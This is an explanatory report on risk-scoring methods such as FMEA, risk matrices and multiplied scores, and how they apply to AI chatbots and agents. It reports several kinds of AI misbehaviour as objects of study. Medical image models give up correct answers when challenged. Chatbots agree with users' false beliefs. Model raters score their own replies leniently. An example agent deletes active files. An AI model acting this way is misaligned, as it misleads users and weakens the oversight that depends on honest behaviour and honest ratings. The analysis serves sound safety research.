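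Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the example behind this result. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each hazard's frequency equals a constant, say 0.75, minus its severity. The matrix divides each scale at 0.5 into low and high. A hazard counts as low risk if both its values are low, and as medium risk if one is high.

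The matrix rates a hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 as medium, but the hazard's risk is only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. It rates a hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 as low, although that hazard's risk is 0.14, four times as high. Every medium hazard on this line has a smaller risk than every low hazard that lies strictly between the cutoffs. Using the matrix to pick the riskier of two such hazards would therefore always give the wrong answer, which is worse than choosing at random.

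Because of the matrix's geometry, no choice of colors can remove such errors completely. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) points out that hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. The curve therefore cuts through cells, and hazards on either side of an edge can be ranked in the wrong order. Most of the difficulty goes away when likelihood and severity are positively correlated, because one hazard is then usually higher on both.

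Cox's proof concerns matrices, and an RPN has finer levels and a third factor. In the example above, ten evenly spaced levels would put the two hazards in the right order. But a team that multiplies logarithmic ratings, which it ought to add, can also do worse than chance. Suppose again that each step is worth a factor of 10, and that three failures have the same detection rating:

| Severity | Occurrence | Product | Actual risk, relative to the last row |
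|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |

Multiplying the ratings puts all three failures in the wrong order. The product tends to rank failures with balanced ratings above those with one high rating and one low one, which are common when the ratings are negatively correlated.

A negative correlation between frequency and severity can put the ranking in the wrong order, but doesn't always. Vatanpour and colleagues tested this on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation was −0.81, yet their matrix still placed the observed medium risks above the observed low ones. It grouped together low risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but it reversed the order of risks only after they added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that Cox's concern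 was valid but limited in practice. Their matrix used logarithmic scales for both factors and did not multiply the ratings, which may have helped.

### Whether AI failures fit the pattern

The chatbot has the pattern that worried Cox, since its most severe failure mode is the rarest and its mildest is the most common. But the worksheet is invented, and there is little evidence from real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which a language model might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of interactions, or about 1 in 1,300. Technical subjects such as software development dominated use but posed minimal risk, while high-risk subjects made up a smaller share. This is consistent with a negative correlation, but it compares subjects, and a worksheet would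 need the same comparison for failure modes.

Expert opinion is less clear-cut. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already harm people daily, while some graver risks seem relatively unlikely. But the 272 experts they surveyed gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years, assuming no additional AI-specific safeguards. These estimates are beliefs about risks to society, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. They can't show whether frequency and severity are negatively correlated among a particular chatbot's failures.

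There is good reason to expect that severity and frequency are often negatively correlated. Vatanpour and colleagues argue that safety work itself creates this correlation, because people try hardest to prevent the most serious hazards and so make them rarer. An AI company that trains its model most heavily against dangerous answers would produce the same effect. So would a carmaker that puts most of its effort into the brakes, so this isn't peculiar to AI.

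The number of conversations may matter more. In the car industry table that Brennan reproduces, every failure rarer than 1 in 1.5 million gets an occurrence rating of 1. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 50 failures a day at a rate of 1 in 2 million and one every 20 days at a rate of 1 in 2 billion, but both rates would get a 1. Some scales for AI are coarser. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a five-level matrix for general-purpose AI in which the lowest likelihood level could cover everything under 1%. If the company counted likelihood per conversation, that level would include both emotional dependence at 1 in 10,000 and the dangerous dose at 1 in a million.

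A single row can also combine common mild harms with rare grave ones. Agreeing with a false belief usually does little damage, but the belief might be that two medicines are safe to take together. If one missed case in 10,000 does 100,000 units of harm and the rest do 1 unit each, the average harm rises from 1 to about 11. The expected loss for false beliefs then rises from 0.004 to about 0.044, more than four times that of the dangerous dose. A severity rating of 4 fits the typical case but leaves out most of the expected harm. Mechanical failures can have varied consequences too, but a general-purpose chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so its safety team will find it harder to list the rare grave cases and give them separate rows.

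## How far raters disagree

The rankings so far all start from one team's ratings. A second team could rate the same chatbot differently, and it could also list different failure modes. Two teams that score the same failure differently can still discuss the score, but no scoring method can rank a failure that a team left off its worksheet.

Even full agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different people give the same case the same rating, which is different from validity, or how well the rating measures what it is meant to measure. Three engineers who all read the detection scale backwards would agree perfectly and still rank the easily caught failures too high. But poor reliability does limit validity, because ratings that depend mostly on who gives them can't measure the risk very well.

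A simple percentage can overstate agreement, because two people who mark nearly every case as harmless will usually agree even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *Development and validation of a questionnaire for analyzing real-life falls*, two teams watching videos of falls in long-term care gave the same answer 87% of the time on average, but the average kappa was 0.69.

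### Two teams and one drug process

In 2009, Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyze the same process independently. The process was prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers invited 70 staff at two large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust, and 14 took part. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, an essay for medical laboratories, sets out the results:

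| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the process | 8 | 10 | Not given |
| Sub-processes | 23 | 29 | Not given |
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Top five failure modes | 5 | 5 | None |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of the RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The two teams listed about 83 different failure modes in total, and only about one in five appeared on both lists. Their recommendations, which are what a hospital would act on, overlapped even less, with 9 of 56 in common.

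The gap between the totals is less alarming than it looks. Across 50 failure modes, the totals average about 23 and 90. A failure rated 3 on every scale scores 27, and one rated 4.5 on every scale scores 91, so ratings about a point and a half higher on each scale could account for the gap. A team that is consistently harsher can still put the failures in the same order. The teams' top fives had no failure in common, which is more serious because the hospital's first priorities would have depended on which team it asked. Some of that disagreement must come from which failures each team listed rather than how it scored them, since a team can't rank a failure it never wrote down.

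Shebl and colleagues found that both teams identified the same main steps as a researcher who observed the work on the wards, and they see more value in this mapping than in the scores. Westgard's conclusion that the teams differed in every aspect of the analysis is therefore too strong for the mapping stage, which came first.

One pair of teams can't show how far teams typically differ, and part of the gap may reflect a real difference in risk if the two hospitals handled the drugs differently. But the teams worked for the same trust and studied the same drugs, and teams with less in common would probably not agree more closely. *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, which describes a course for radiotherapy staff, warns against directly comparing RPNs from different groups.

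### Failures that the teams missed

In their 2012 study of whether the two analyses were valid, Shebl and colleagues sent the results to the 56 invited staff who had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One said that the teams had overlooked important failures, such as those in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight, and that some failures deserved a much higher priority.

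The trust's incident database provided a less subjective check. It held 52 reports involving the two drugs from January 2006 to January 2009, and 22 of these concerned the kind of use that the teams had analyzed. Thirteen of the 22 described types of failure that the teams had listed. Neither team had listed the types in the other nine, of which seven involved omitted doses and two involved a prescriber specifying the wrong route. Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure in the database.

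The teams' occurrence ratings had little relation to the number of reports. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams' severity ratings were also higher, mostly between 5 and 7, although every matching report recorded no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst effects of a failure, whereas the staff reporting an incident had seen what happened.

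But incident reports are a poor measure of frequency. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events found in a review of patient records. At that rate, 22 reports would correspond to about 370 incidents in three years, or one every three days. The teams' estimates may therefore have been more accurate than the database.

The sample is also too small to rule out a relation. Shebl and colleagues report correlations of 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for frequency and describe neither as significant. But a correlation as strong as 0.77 would have been significant with as few as eight pairs. Either there were fewer than eight pairs or the two figures are really p-values.

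An incomplete database can't show that a failure is rare, but seven reports of omitted doses are enough to show that they happen, so underreporting doesn't excuse the gap. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) found a similar gap at a UK cancer center. A seven-person team had listed ways lung radiotherapy could go wrong, but 13 of the 38 incidents that staff reported over two years matched none of the listed failure modes. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times, so most of the failures the team missed were administrative.

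### Combining the scores within a team

Members of the same team also disagree, and the worksheet has room for only one rating on each scale. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had one team use two procedures to score 30 possible errors in giving chemotherapy. In one, members rated each error independently and the researchers averaged the ratings. In the other, the team discussed each error and agreed on a rating. The two procedures gave different scores to almost three-fifths of the errors, and for just over a third the difference was substantial. Almost twice as many errors reached the threshold for action by consensus as by averaging.

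The people and the list of errors were the same both times, so the procedure alone changed which errors the hospital would have to act on. Ashley and Armitage prefer consensus because members can explain their ratings and resolve their differences. However, *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2013), a study in an operations management journal, found that groups ranked failures better than individuals did, and that combining the input of people who had not conferred worked as well as group consensus. The two findings are compatible, since two procedures can produce different scores and still be equally useful for ranking failures.

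Under Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, teams average ratings from adjacent categories but must reach total consensus on anything further apart, even if only one person is holding out. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures independently, and the team then settled their differences in discussion without formally recording them. With either procedure, a reader who sees an occurrence rating of 5 in the finished worksheet can't tell whether everyone said 5 at first or half the team said 2 and the other half 8.

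Studies that record individual ratings find wide gaps between raters. Gilmore and Rowbottom initially sent 34 failure modes to their team. For half of them, members' ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points on the ten-point scale.

Nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centers developed and scored a list of 63 failure modes in *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026). Rewriting vague failure modes as concrete scenarios brought their ratings closer together. But even after discussion, they disagreed more about detection than about severity or occurrence, partly because their centers used different equipment, software and workflows.

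Some of that disagreement reflects real differences, because one hospital may catch an error that another would miss. Likewise, two AI companies with different logging practices could correctly give the same chatbot behavior different detection ratings.

Raters may agree more when the categories are coarser. Johnson, Gillin and colleagues (2014) had a team at a Texas cancer center rate 81 steps in radiotherapy, then ranked the steps by average RPN and divided them evenly into high, intermediate and low risk. The team reviewed the groups and recommended moving only ten steps. In a conference abstract from the *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting*, Johnson and colleagues conclude that people agree much more on the risk group than on the exact RPN.

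This is weak evidence, because the team was reviewing groups based on its own ratings and no second team sorted the steps independently. The lowest RPN in the intermediate group was 74.3 and the highest in the low group was 74.1, so a tiny change in one person's rating could have moved a step from one group to the other. Coarse groups also make chance agreement more likely. Two people sorting steps at random into three equal groups would agree a third of the time.

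Broad categories also lose information. McElroy, Khorzad and colleagues (2016) found in *Failure mode and effects analysis* that a simple high, medium or low rating identified 22 of the 24 failures with an RPN of 300 or more as high risk, but only 6 of the 12 failures that scored highest on a separate criticality index.

### What a one-point difference does to the ranking

Multiplication compounds small disagreements. Suppose a second team's ratings of the chatbot differ from the first team's by no more than one point each:

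| Failure mode | RPN | Every rating one point lower | Every rating one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | 72 | 8 × 1 × 3 = 24 | 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 192 | 3 × 7 × 5 = 105 | 5 × 9 × 7 = 315 |
| Emotional dependence built up over months | 240 | 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 | 7 × 6 × 9 = 378 |

The ranges overlap, so any of the three failures can rank first, but the dangerous dose does so only if it gets its maximum of 150 and emotional dependence gets its minimum of 140. If each rating independently had an equal chance of falling by a point, staying the same or rising by a point, the dangerous dose would rank first in only about one in 2,800 worksheets. Agreement with false beliefs would outrank emotional dependence in about a quarter of them.

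A threshold of 100 gives a more stable result for agreement with false beliefs and emotional dependence, whose scores would always exceed it. The score for the dangerous dose would exceed it in almost one worksheet in five.

A one-point change in a rating changes the RPN by the largest percentage when that rating is the lowest of the three. Raising the occurrence rating of the dose failure from 2 to 3 increases its RPN by half, while raising the occurrence rating of the false-beliefs failure from 8 to 9 increases its RPN by an eighth. Rare failures therefore tend to have the least certain RPNs, which is a problem when some of them are also the most severe.

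Assuming that raters differ by only one point is optimistic, given the gaps that Gilmore and Rowbottom found. If the second team gave the dangerous dose an occurrence rating of 7 instead of 2 and agreed with the first team on everything else, the dose's RPN would rise from 72 to 252 and the dose would rank first.

### How well people agree about AI behavior

People can agree fairly well on whether an AI-related behavior is present. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 transcripts of adults' conversations with AI companions on Character.AI and Replika. They drew up 14 signs of emotional overreliance, such as treating the AI as the only one who can meet the user's needs, and 35 kinds of harm. For each transcript, three to five coders independently marked which of these appeared in each turn.

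Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters and lets their number vary. They could calculate it for 36 of the 49 labels. The median was 0.76, and 34 of the 36 reached at least 0.60. The label for compulsively returning to the AI had the lowest alpha, 0.53, and appeared only once in the final data.

These are good results, but the coders had advantages that an ordinary safety team would lack. They had all co-written the paper, and they had practiced on five transcripts in two rounds, discussing their disagreements after each round. They only had to decide whether something was present, while an FMEA team must also rate how severe it is.

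In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users with vulnerabilities such as depression or psychosis in conversations with nine chatbots. Then 27 doctors rated individual exchanges from 1 (a safe and appropriate reply) to 10 (a clearly harmful one). At least two doctors rated each of 104 exchanges.

The doctors agreed only weakly. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the cases and not from the raters, was 0.31. The correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange was 0.41, but Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated it after subtracting each doctor's average rating, which removed differences in strictness. An RPN uses unadjusted ratings, so an 8 from a strict rater counts the same as an 8 from a lenient one.

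More training might have helped the doctors agree. They had an instruction sheet with examples, but a typical session covered 16 exchanges in 22 minutes. Only ten doctors stated a specialty, and none was a psychiatrist. It is unclear how much of the contrast with Nguyen and colleagues comes from the harder question and how much from the raters' preparation.

Two smaller studies of medical advice from AI also found weak agreement on safety. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, the intraclass correlation for patient safety was 0.25 for a single rater and 0.49 for the average of three. In *To trust or not to trust*, reviewers twice rated the safety of AI answers about laryngeal cancer. The kappas between each reviewer's first and second ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, so some of the inconsistency comes from reviewers changing their own ratings.

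The evidence shows serious disagreement about severity in both AI and hospitals, but it is hard to say whether AI is worse because the studies measure different things. Gilmore and Rowbottom report the gap between the highest and lowest of several ratings, which tends to widen as more people take part and can't be converted into a correlation. The AI studies also had people rate a reply they could read, whereas a hospital team has to imagine the events it rates. Having a reply to read should make agreement easier, yet the doctors rating AI replies still agreed poorly.

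None of these AI studies had two teams independently list the failures of the same product, so there is no figure to compare with the 17 shared failure modes in the antibiotics study. Two lists for a general-purpose chatbot might overlap even less, because a chatbot has many more uses than an antibiotic. The comparison with engineering is even less certain, because the hospital studies are weak evidence about carmakers' teams, which may have more practice with FMEA and better records of past failures.

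### Whether consistent AI raters would be valid

Companies can get far more consistent ratings by using language models as raters. Weilnhammer and colleagues had two models from different developers score whole conversations, and the models' overall risk scores had a correlation of 0.91. When the researchers reworded the scoring rules without changing their meaning, one model's scores barely changed, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96. Consistency isn't the only thing that matters in a rating, but AI raters would largely solve that part of the problem.

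The evidence that the scores are also valid is weaker. An AI rater's scores for single exchanges correlated at 0.49 with individual doctors' ratings, higher than the 0.41 between two doctors. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings were at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. But an AI rater can exceed 0.41 without being very accurate, because two doctors' inconsistency lowers that figure and only one doctor's lowers the AI rater's correlation.

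If two doctors' ratings have a correlation of 0.41, even a perfect measure of their shared judgment would have a correlation of only about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with one doctor's ratings. Dividing the AI rater's 0.49 by 0.64 gives a rough estimate of 0.77 for its correlation with the shared judgment. That is respectable, but lower than the 0.91 between the two AI models, which may therefore agree partly for reasons that doctors don't share, such as similar training data. The comparison is approximate because the 0.91 is for whole conversations.

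Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether an AI rater could tell high-risk replies from low-risk ones. It scored the high-risk reply higher about 98% of the time. But the researchers had produced these replies by giving a chatbot the AI rater's own description of a scale and telling it to write a reply that would score 1 or 10. The test shows that the rater can recognize extreme examples of what its scales describe, but not that those descriptions match what harms people or that the rater can separate a 4 from a 6.

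A psychiatrist's ratings of whole conversations agreed well with the automated scores (intraclass correlation 0.73). But the psychiatrist had co-written the paper and helped design the evaluation, so an outside psychiatrist might agree less.

AI raters can also share a bias. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models rated their own replies as less concerning than those of other models. A company that used its chatbot's own model as the rater could therefore get low severity ratings every time. Repeating the ratings would not reveal the bias, and averaging them would not remove it, because averaging reduces only random error.

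Converting a model's score into a final rating can also cause problems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the record of an AI agent's work and scores the severity of each error from 0 to 10. The researchers then convert each score into one of three weights: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

Their instructions to the model describe scores from 6 to 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal information as an example, but the conversion treats scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. An error that scores 7 is high under the instructions but ends up as medium, with half the maximum weight. This mismatch would occur even if the model scored with perfect consistency. The researchers acknowledge that using a language model as the rater raises its own reliability concerns, and they leave human validation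 to future work.

Validity also depends on what the company wants to know. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of emotional overreliance in 72 of their 114 transcripts but observable harm in only about 12, so at least 60 of the 72 showed no harm. An AI rater that detected overreliance perfectly would be a valid measure of that behavior, but a company that treated its output as a severity rating would be assuming harm that most of these transcripts don't show. Harm might still have happened outside the conversation, where neither a human nor an AI rater could see it.

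## Multiplied scores in published AI risk assessments

The chatbot's worksheet is invented, but a few real assessments of AI systems combine scores for likelihood, severity and detection, or similar factors. None uses the RPN exactly, so some, but not all, of the classical criticisms apply to each.

### How common such scores are

Few AI developers appear to score risks by multiplying ratings. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. Of these, only the chipmaker NVIDIA appears to multiply ratings.

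In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the same twelve policies for SaferAI. They found that Cohere also rates likelihood and severity, but most of the others rely on thresholds. Amazon, for instance, promises extra safeguards once a model could help a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some critics want sharper thresholds rather than scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, urges OpenAI to make its thresholds "measurable".

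Researchers rate AI failures in more varied ways. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scores the ways a test of language models could mislead the people who rely on it. The method has no detection rating, and every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1.0. The test's creators earn points by reducing a failure mode's likelihood or severity.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, grade twelve example failures of AI agents as either critical or high, using four criteria that include ease of detection. The grades are not numbers, so nobody can multiply them by mistake, but seven of the twelve failures are tied at "high". Those seven include an agent that deletes active files because their names contain "old", while an agent that sends spam to get more email responses is graded critical. Syed and colleagues call the grades illustrative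 and say they have not validated them.

### NVIDIA's formula

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe the method that NVIDIA has applied since August 2025. They write that NVIDIA is not currently developing frontier models, meaning models more capable than any in existence, but that its existing risk framework would cover them. The framework gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

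Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first bracket stands for severity and the second for what NVIDIA calls observability. The ratings come from this table:

| Rating | Lowest | In between | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability: 1 | Low: 2, medium: 3 | High: 4 |
| Duration | Transient: 0.5 | Intermittent: 1 | Permanent: 2 |
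| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative: 0.5 | Rapid: 1 | Instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable: 0.5 | Hard to detect: 1 | Latent faults: 2 |
| Predictability | Localized: 0.5 | Uniform: 1 | Random: 2 |

The biggest problem is that no term measures how bad the harm is. Simkin and colleagues define severity as a hazard's impact, but the formula measures only how long the harm lasts and how fast it arrives. An error that instantly and permanently deletes a shopping list gets the maximum severity of 4, the same as an error that kills someone instantly. A poisoning that takes several hours to kill would get only 3.

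The formula also gives lower scores to slow harm. A permanent harm that builds up gradually gets a severity of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. A transient harm that happens instantly also gets 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the two hazards tie if their other ratings are equal.

One reason to count speed is that slow harm leaves more time to step in. Simkin and colleagues recommend human oversight partly because it slows down harmful automated actions. But people can use the extra time only if they notice the harm, and the formula lowers the score for slow harm just as much when the harm is hidden as when it is obvious. Slow harm is also hard to rate.

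The chatbot's three failure modes show how this works. NVIDIA doesn't define the levels in detail, so other ratings would be defensible:

| Failure mode | Frequency | Severity | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 3 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 4 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
| Emotional dependence built up over months | 3 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 22.5 |

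The order is the same as with the RPN. The worst possible observability would raise the dangerous dose's score to 12, but it would still rank last. Emotional dependence ranks first, but it would score 36 if it set in instantly.

The ordinal objection applies fully to both the additions and the multiplications. If the four ratings inside the brackets used a scale of 1, 2, 3 instead of 0.5, 1, 2, the scores would be 10 for the dose, 64 for false beliefs and 60 for dependence, so the top two would change places.

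The frequency ratings aren't tied to numerical probabilities. A high probability counts as four times a very low one, although the real ratio could be many thousands. NVIDIA compiles its list of hazards partly from public incident databases, but these can't supply the missing probabilities. Pan and colleagues point out that AI incident reports rarely record exposure, such as hours of use or the number of times an agent used a tool. Incident counts can't be converted into rates without that information.

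### A score the formula can't produce

Simkin and colleagues' template has one worked row, for a model that could spread disinformation. The row gives the hazard a score of 49 before controls and 5 after. The formula can't produce 49, because each bracket can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the highest score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the next highest is 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. The 324 combinations of ratings give only 36 different scores, so the formula has the same kind of gaps and ties that Bowles found in the RPN.

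The number might be a placeholder, or an average of several people's scores. If it is a mistake for 48, the row's scores are possible, but only under a generous assumption. The template lists three controls: blocking toxic prompts to reduce likelihood, limiting the rate of use to slow the onset, and watermarking the output to make it easier to detect. If each control affects only the rating listed for it, the frequency must drop from 4 to 1 for the score to fall from 48 to 5, for example from 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48 to 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5. Blocking toxic prompts would therefore have to reduce the probability of disinformation from high to very low.

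The reduction matters more than the template's error, which does no harm by itself. A team that follows this example can claim a large fall in risk by lowering a few ratings, without having measured how well any of the controls work.

### Whether relative scores are enough

Simkin and colleagues don't claim that the scores are exact. They write that because people perceive risk differently, the exact number for one risk "does not provide much insight". They are more interested in how risks compare across models and types of harm.

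That resolves the complaint that two teams might give the same hazard different numbers, if one team is just consistently stricter. It doesn't resolve the other criticisms, which are about relative scores. Changing the labels changes which hazard ranks higher, and leaving out the size of the harm makes the comparison between a lost shopping list and a death wrong, not just inexact. Comparing different models also requires the teams that rated them to use the levels the same way.

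In NVIDIA's favor, a separate preliminary assessment, not the score from 1 to 64, determines who must approve a product. It assigns a level from 1 to 5 to each of the product's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and takes the highest. A frontier model gets a 5, which requires approval by an independent committee.

Taking the highest level across the three categories avoids the problems of multiplication. If the five levels mean the same thing in each category, relabeling them without changing their order doesn't change the ranking of products. A low rating in one category also can't cancel out a high rating in another. So a misleading hazard score could make engineers work on the wrong hazard first, but it wouldn't exempt a frontier model from the committee's review.

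### SaferAI's evaluation

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an evaluation of the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. NVIDIA scored 0% for how precisely it defined its risk modeling method. The evaluators could see its table of ratings, but not how NVIDIA decides which rating a hazard deserves or what chain of events leads to the harm.

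NVIDIA did better on prioritizing severe and probable risks, scoring 50%. Stelling and colleagues praised it for splitting severity into two parts and adding observability, which they described as "showing nuance". The praise for splitting severity is hard to accept because neither part measures how much harm a hazard does.

They also found that NVIDIA never states how much risk it will accept. They suggest that it could easily set a maximum for the score after controls, since it already scores hazards before and after controls, but they would prefer a limit on the chance of a given number of deaths or amount of damage. This preference is well founded because a hazard with a very low probability can score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, so a maximum of 20 would accept every such hazard, however many people it might kill.

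Scores were low across all companies, with a median overall score of 18% and a high of 34%, for Anthropic. The summary of NVIDIA's results lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" among its strengths relative to other companies, which is hard to reconcile with the 0%. The evaluation covers what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective.

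### A safety index for medical AI

In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) replaced FMEA's ratings with measurements. They tested six small AI models that answer questions about medical images, three of them specialized in medicine, on 1,151 cases from three collections. The failures they studied were hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image, and sycophancy, in which it gives up a correct answer because someone disagrees.

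To test for sycophancy, they challenged each correct answer in three separate conversations. In one, a senior radiologist disagreed. In another, five radiologists unanimously favored a different answer, and in the last, the latest guidelines did. This test provides two measurements:

- Resistance is the share of challenges in which the model kept its answer.
- The sycophancy score is the average, over all challenges, of the model's original confidence in the answers it gave up, with kept answers counting as zero. Giving up an answer held with 95% confidence therefore counts for more than giving up one held with 50%.

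The hallucination test showed each model a slightly blurred and a heavily blurred version of the same image. It combined the model's predictions in a way that emphasized what the clearer version contributed, then calculated the entropy of the result, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible outputs. The test treated high entropy as a sign of hallucination.

The Clinical Safety Index is the geometric mean of three terms:

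Index = cube root of [(1 − entropy) × resistance × (1 − sycophancy score)]

Unlike with an RPN, a higher index is better. The highest of the 18 results for the six models and three collections was 0.339, for a general-purpose model called IDEFICS2 on a collection of radiology images.

The objection to multiplying ordinal scores doesn't apply to the two measurements of sycophancy. A model with a resistance of 0.3 withstands twice as many challenges as one with a resistance of 0.15, so multiplying resistance makes sense. Software calculates the index, so there are no raters to disagree. Taking the cube root doesn't change the ranking.

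The index is less closely related to FMEA than its formula makes it appear. It compares models, whereas an RPN compares the failures of one product. Aranya and Desai match resistance to the detection rating, but resistance measures whether the model gives in, not whether anyone notices an error. A hospital that had a physician check every answer would get the same index as one that checked none. They match the sycophancy score to severity, but the score depends on the model's confidence, not on what happens to the patient, so giving up a correct cancer diagnosis counts no more than giving up a correct answer about a trivial detail.

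Two of the three terms, resistance and the sycophancy score, also measure nearly the same thing, so the index counts giving in twice and hallucination once. Aranya and Desai regard the two as distinct because one records how often a model gives in and the other how confident it is when it does. But they found a correlation of −0.80 between them, because the sycophancy score also depends on how often the model gives in. For example, LLaVA-Med, one of the medical models, gave in to 86.1% of challenges on the radiology collection, and its average confidence was 0.786. Multiplying these gives 0.677, almost exactly its sycophancy score of 0.675.

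The hallucination term is one minus the entropy, but entropy is not a percentage and can exceed 1, as it did for two models on the pathology collection. The term is then negative, so Aranya and Desai replace any term below 0.01 with 0.01.

Entropy values also depend on the unit. Machine learning software usually calculates entropy with natural logarithms, and converting the result to bits multiplies it by about 1.44. If Aranya and Desai followed the usual practice, reporting entropy in bits would cut IDEFICS2's index on the radiology collection from 0.339 to about 0.11 and LLaVA-Med's from 0.257 to about 0.16. LLaVA-Med would then rank first. Entropy is on a ratio scale, but the ranking depends on the unit because the index subtracts entropy from 1 before multiplying.

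The minimum of 0.01 can also change the ranking. On the same collection, Qwen3-VL gave in to every challenge, and LLaVA-1.5 withstood 0.6% of them. The minimum raises both resistance scores to 0.01, so Qwen3-VL has the higher index, 0.084 against 0.052, because it hallucinates less. With a minimum of 0.001, LLaVA-1.5 would have the higher index, 0.044 against 0.039.

So rankings can reverse even when the inputs are measured, if the formula contains arbitrary choices. The ranking also varies with the test cases, since a different model came first on each of the three collections.

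Aranya and Desai conclude from the low values that "no model is safe". But they write that they have not calibrated the index against clinical outcomes and that readers should use it only to compare models. Their raw results support the conclusion better than the index does, because even IDEFICS2, the most resistant model on the radiology collection, gave up its correct answer in about 70% of challenges.

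### Sorting an audit system's failures

FMEA teams usually rate failures before they happen. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to sort failures that monitoring software had already found. They ran an AI financial auditing system 220 times on synthetic company documents, with one planted error in each of 100 runs. The monitors reported 10,453 findings.

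The method assesses risk by severity, probability and exposure. Exposure means how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. The method omits the detection rating, which makes sense at this stage because a monitor has already detected everything on the list. But without that rating, it can't give priority to failures the monitors tend to miss.

Boston and colleagues sorted the experiment's findings by severity alone, because one system in a simulation gave them no realistic basis for estimating probability and exposure. The results therefore avoid the problems of multiplying ratings, but the experiment didn't test this three-factor assessment and is no evidence that a multiplied score would work. Disagreement between raters wasn't a problem either, because fixed rules assigned the severities.

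The rules sent 243 findings to people and left the other 10,210 to automated tracking. Of the 243, 220 came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden Mac files as documents that the audit system should have processed. Boston and colleagues acknowledge this and note that without those 220 the workload would have fallen to 23 findings, but a smaller workload is useful only if it includes the important findings.

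An important defect made the audit system try to read every document as if it were an invoice, which produced 10,057 findings. Each got the second-lowest of four severity levels, so the rules sent none of them to a person. Yet the defect helped to hide all the planted errors, because the monitors reported much the same findings whether or not a run contained one.

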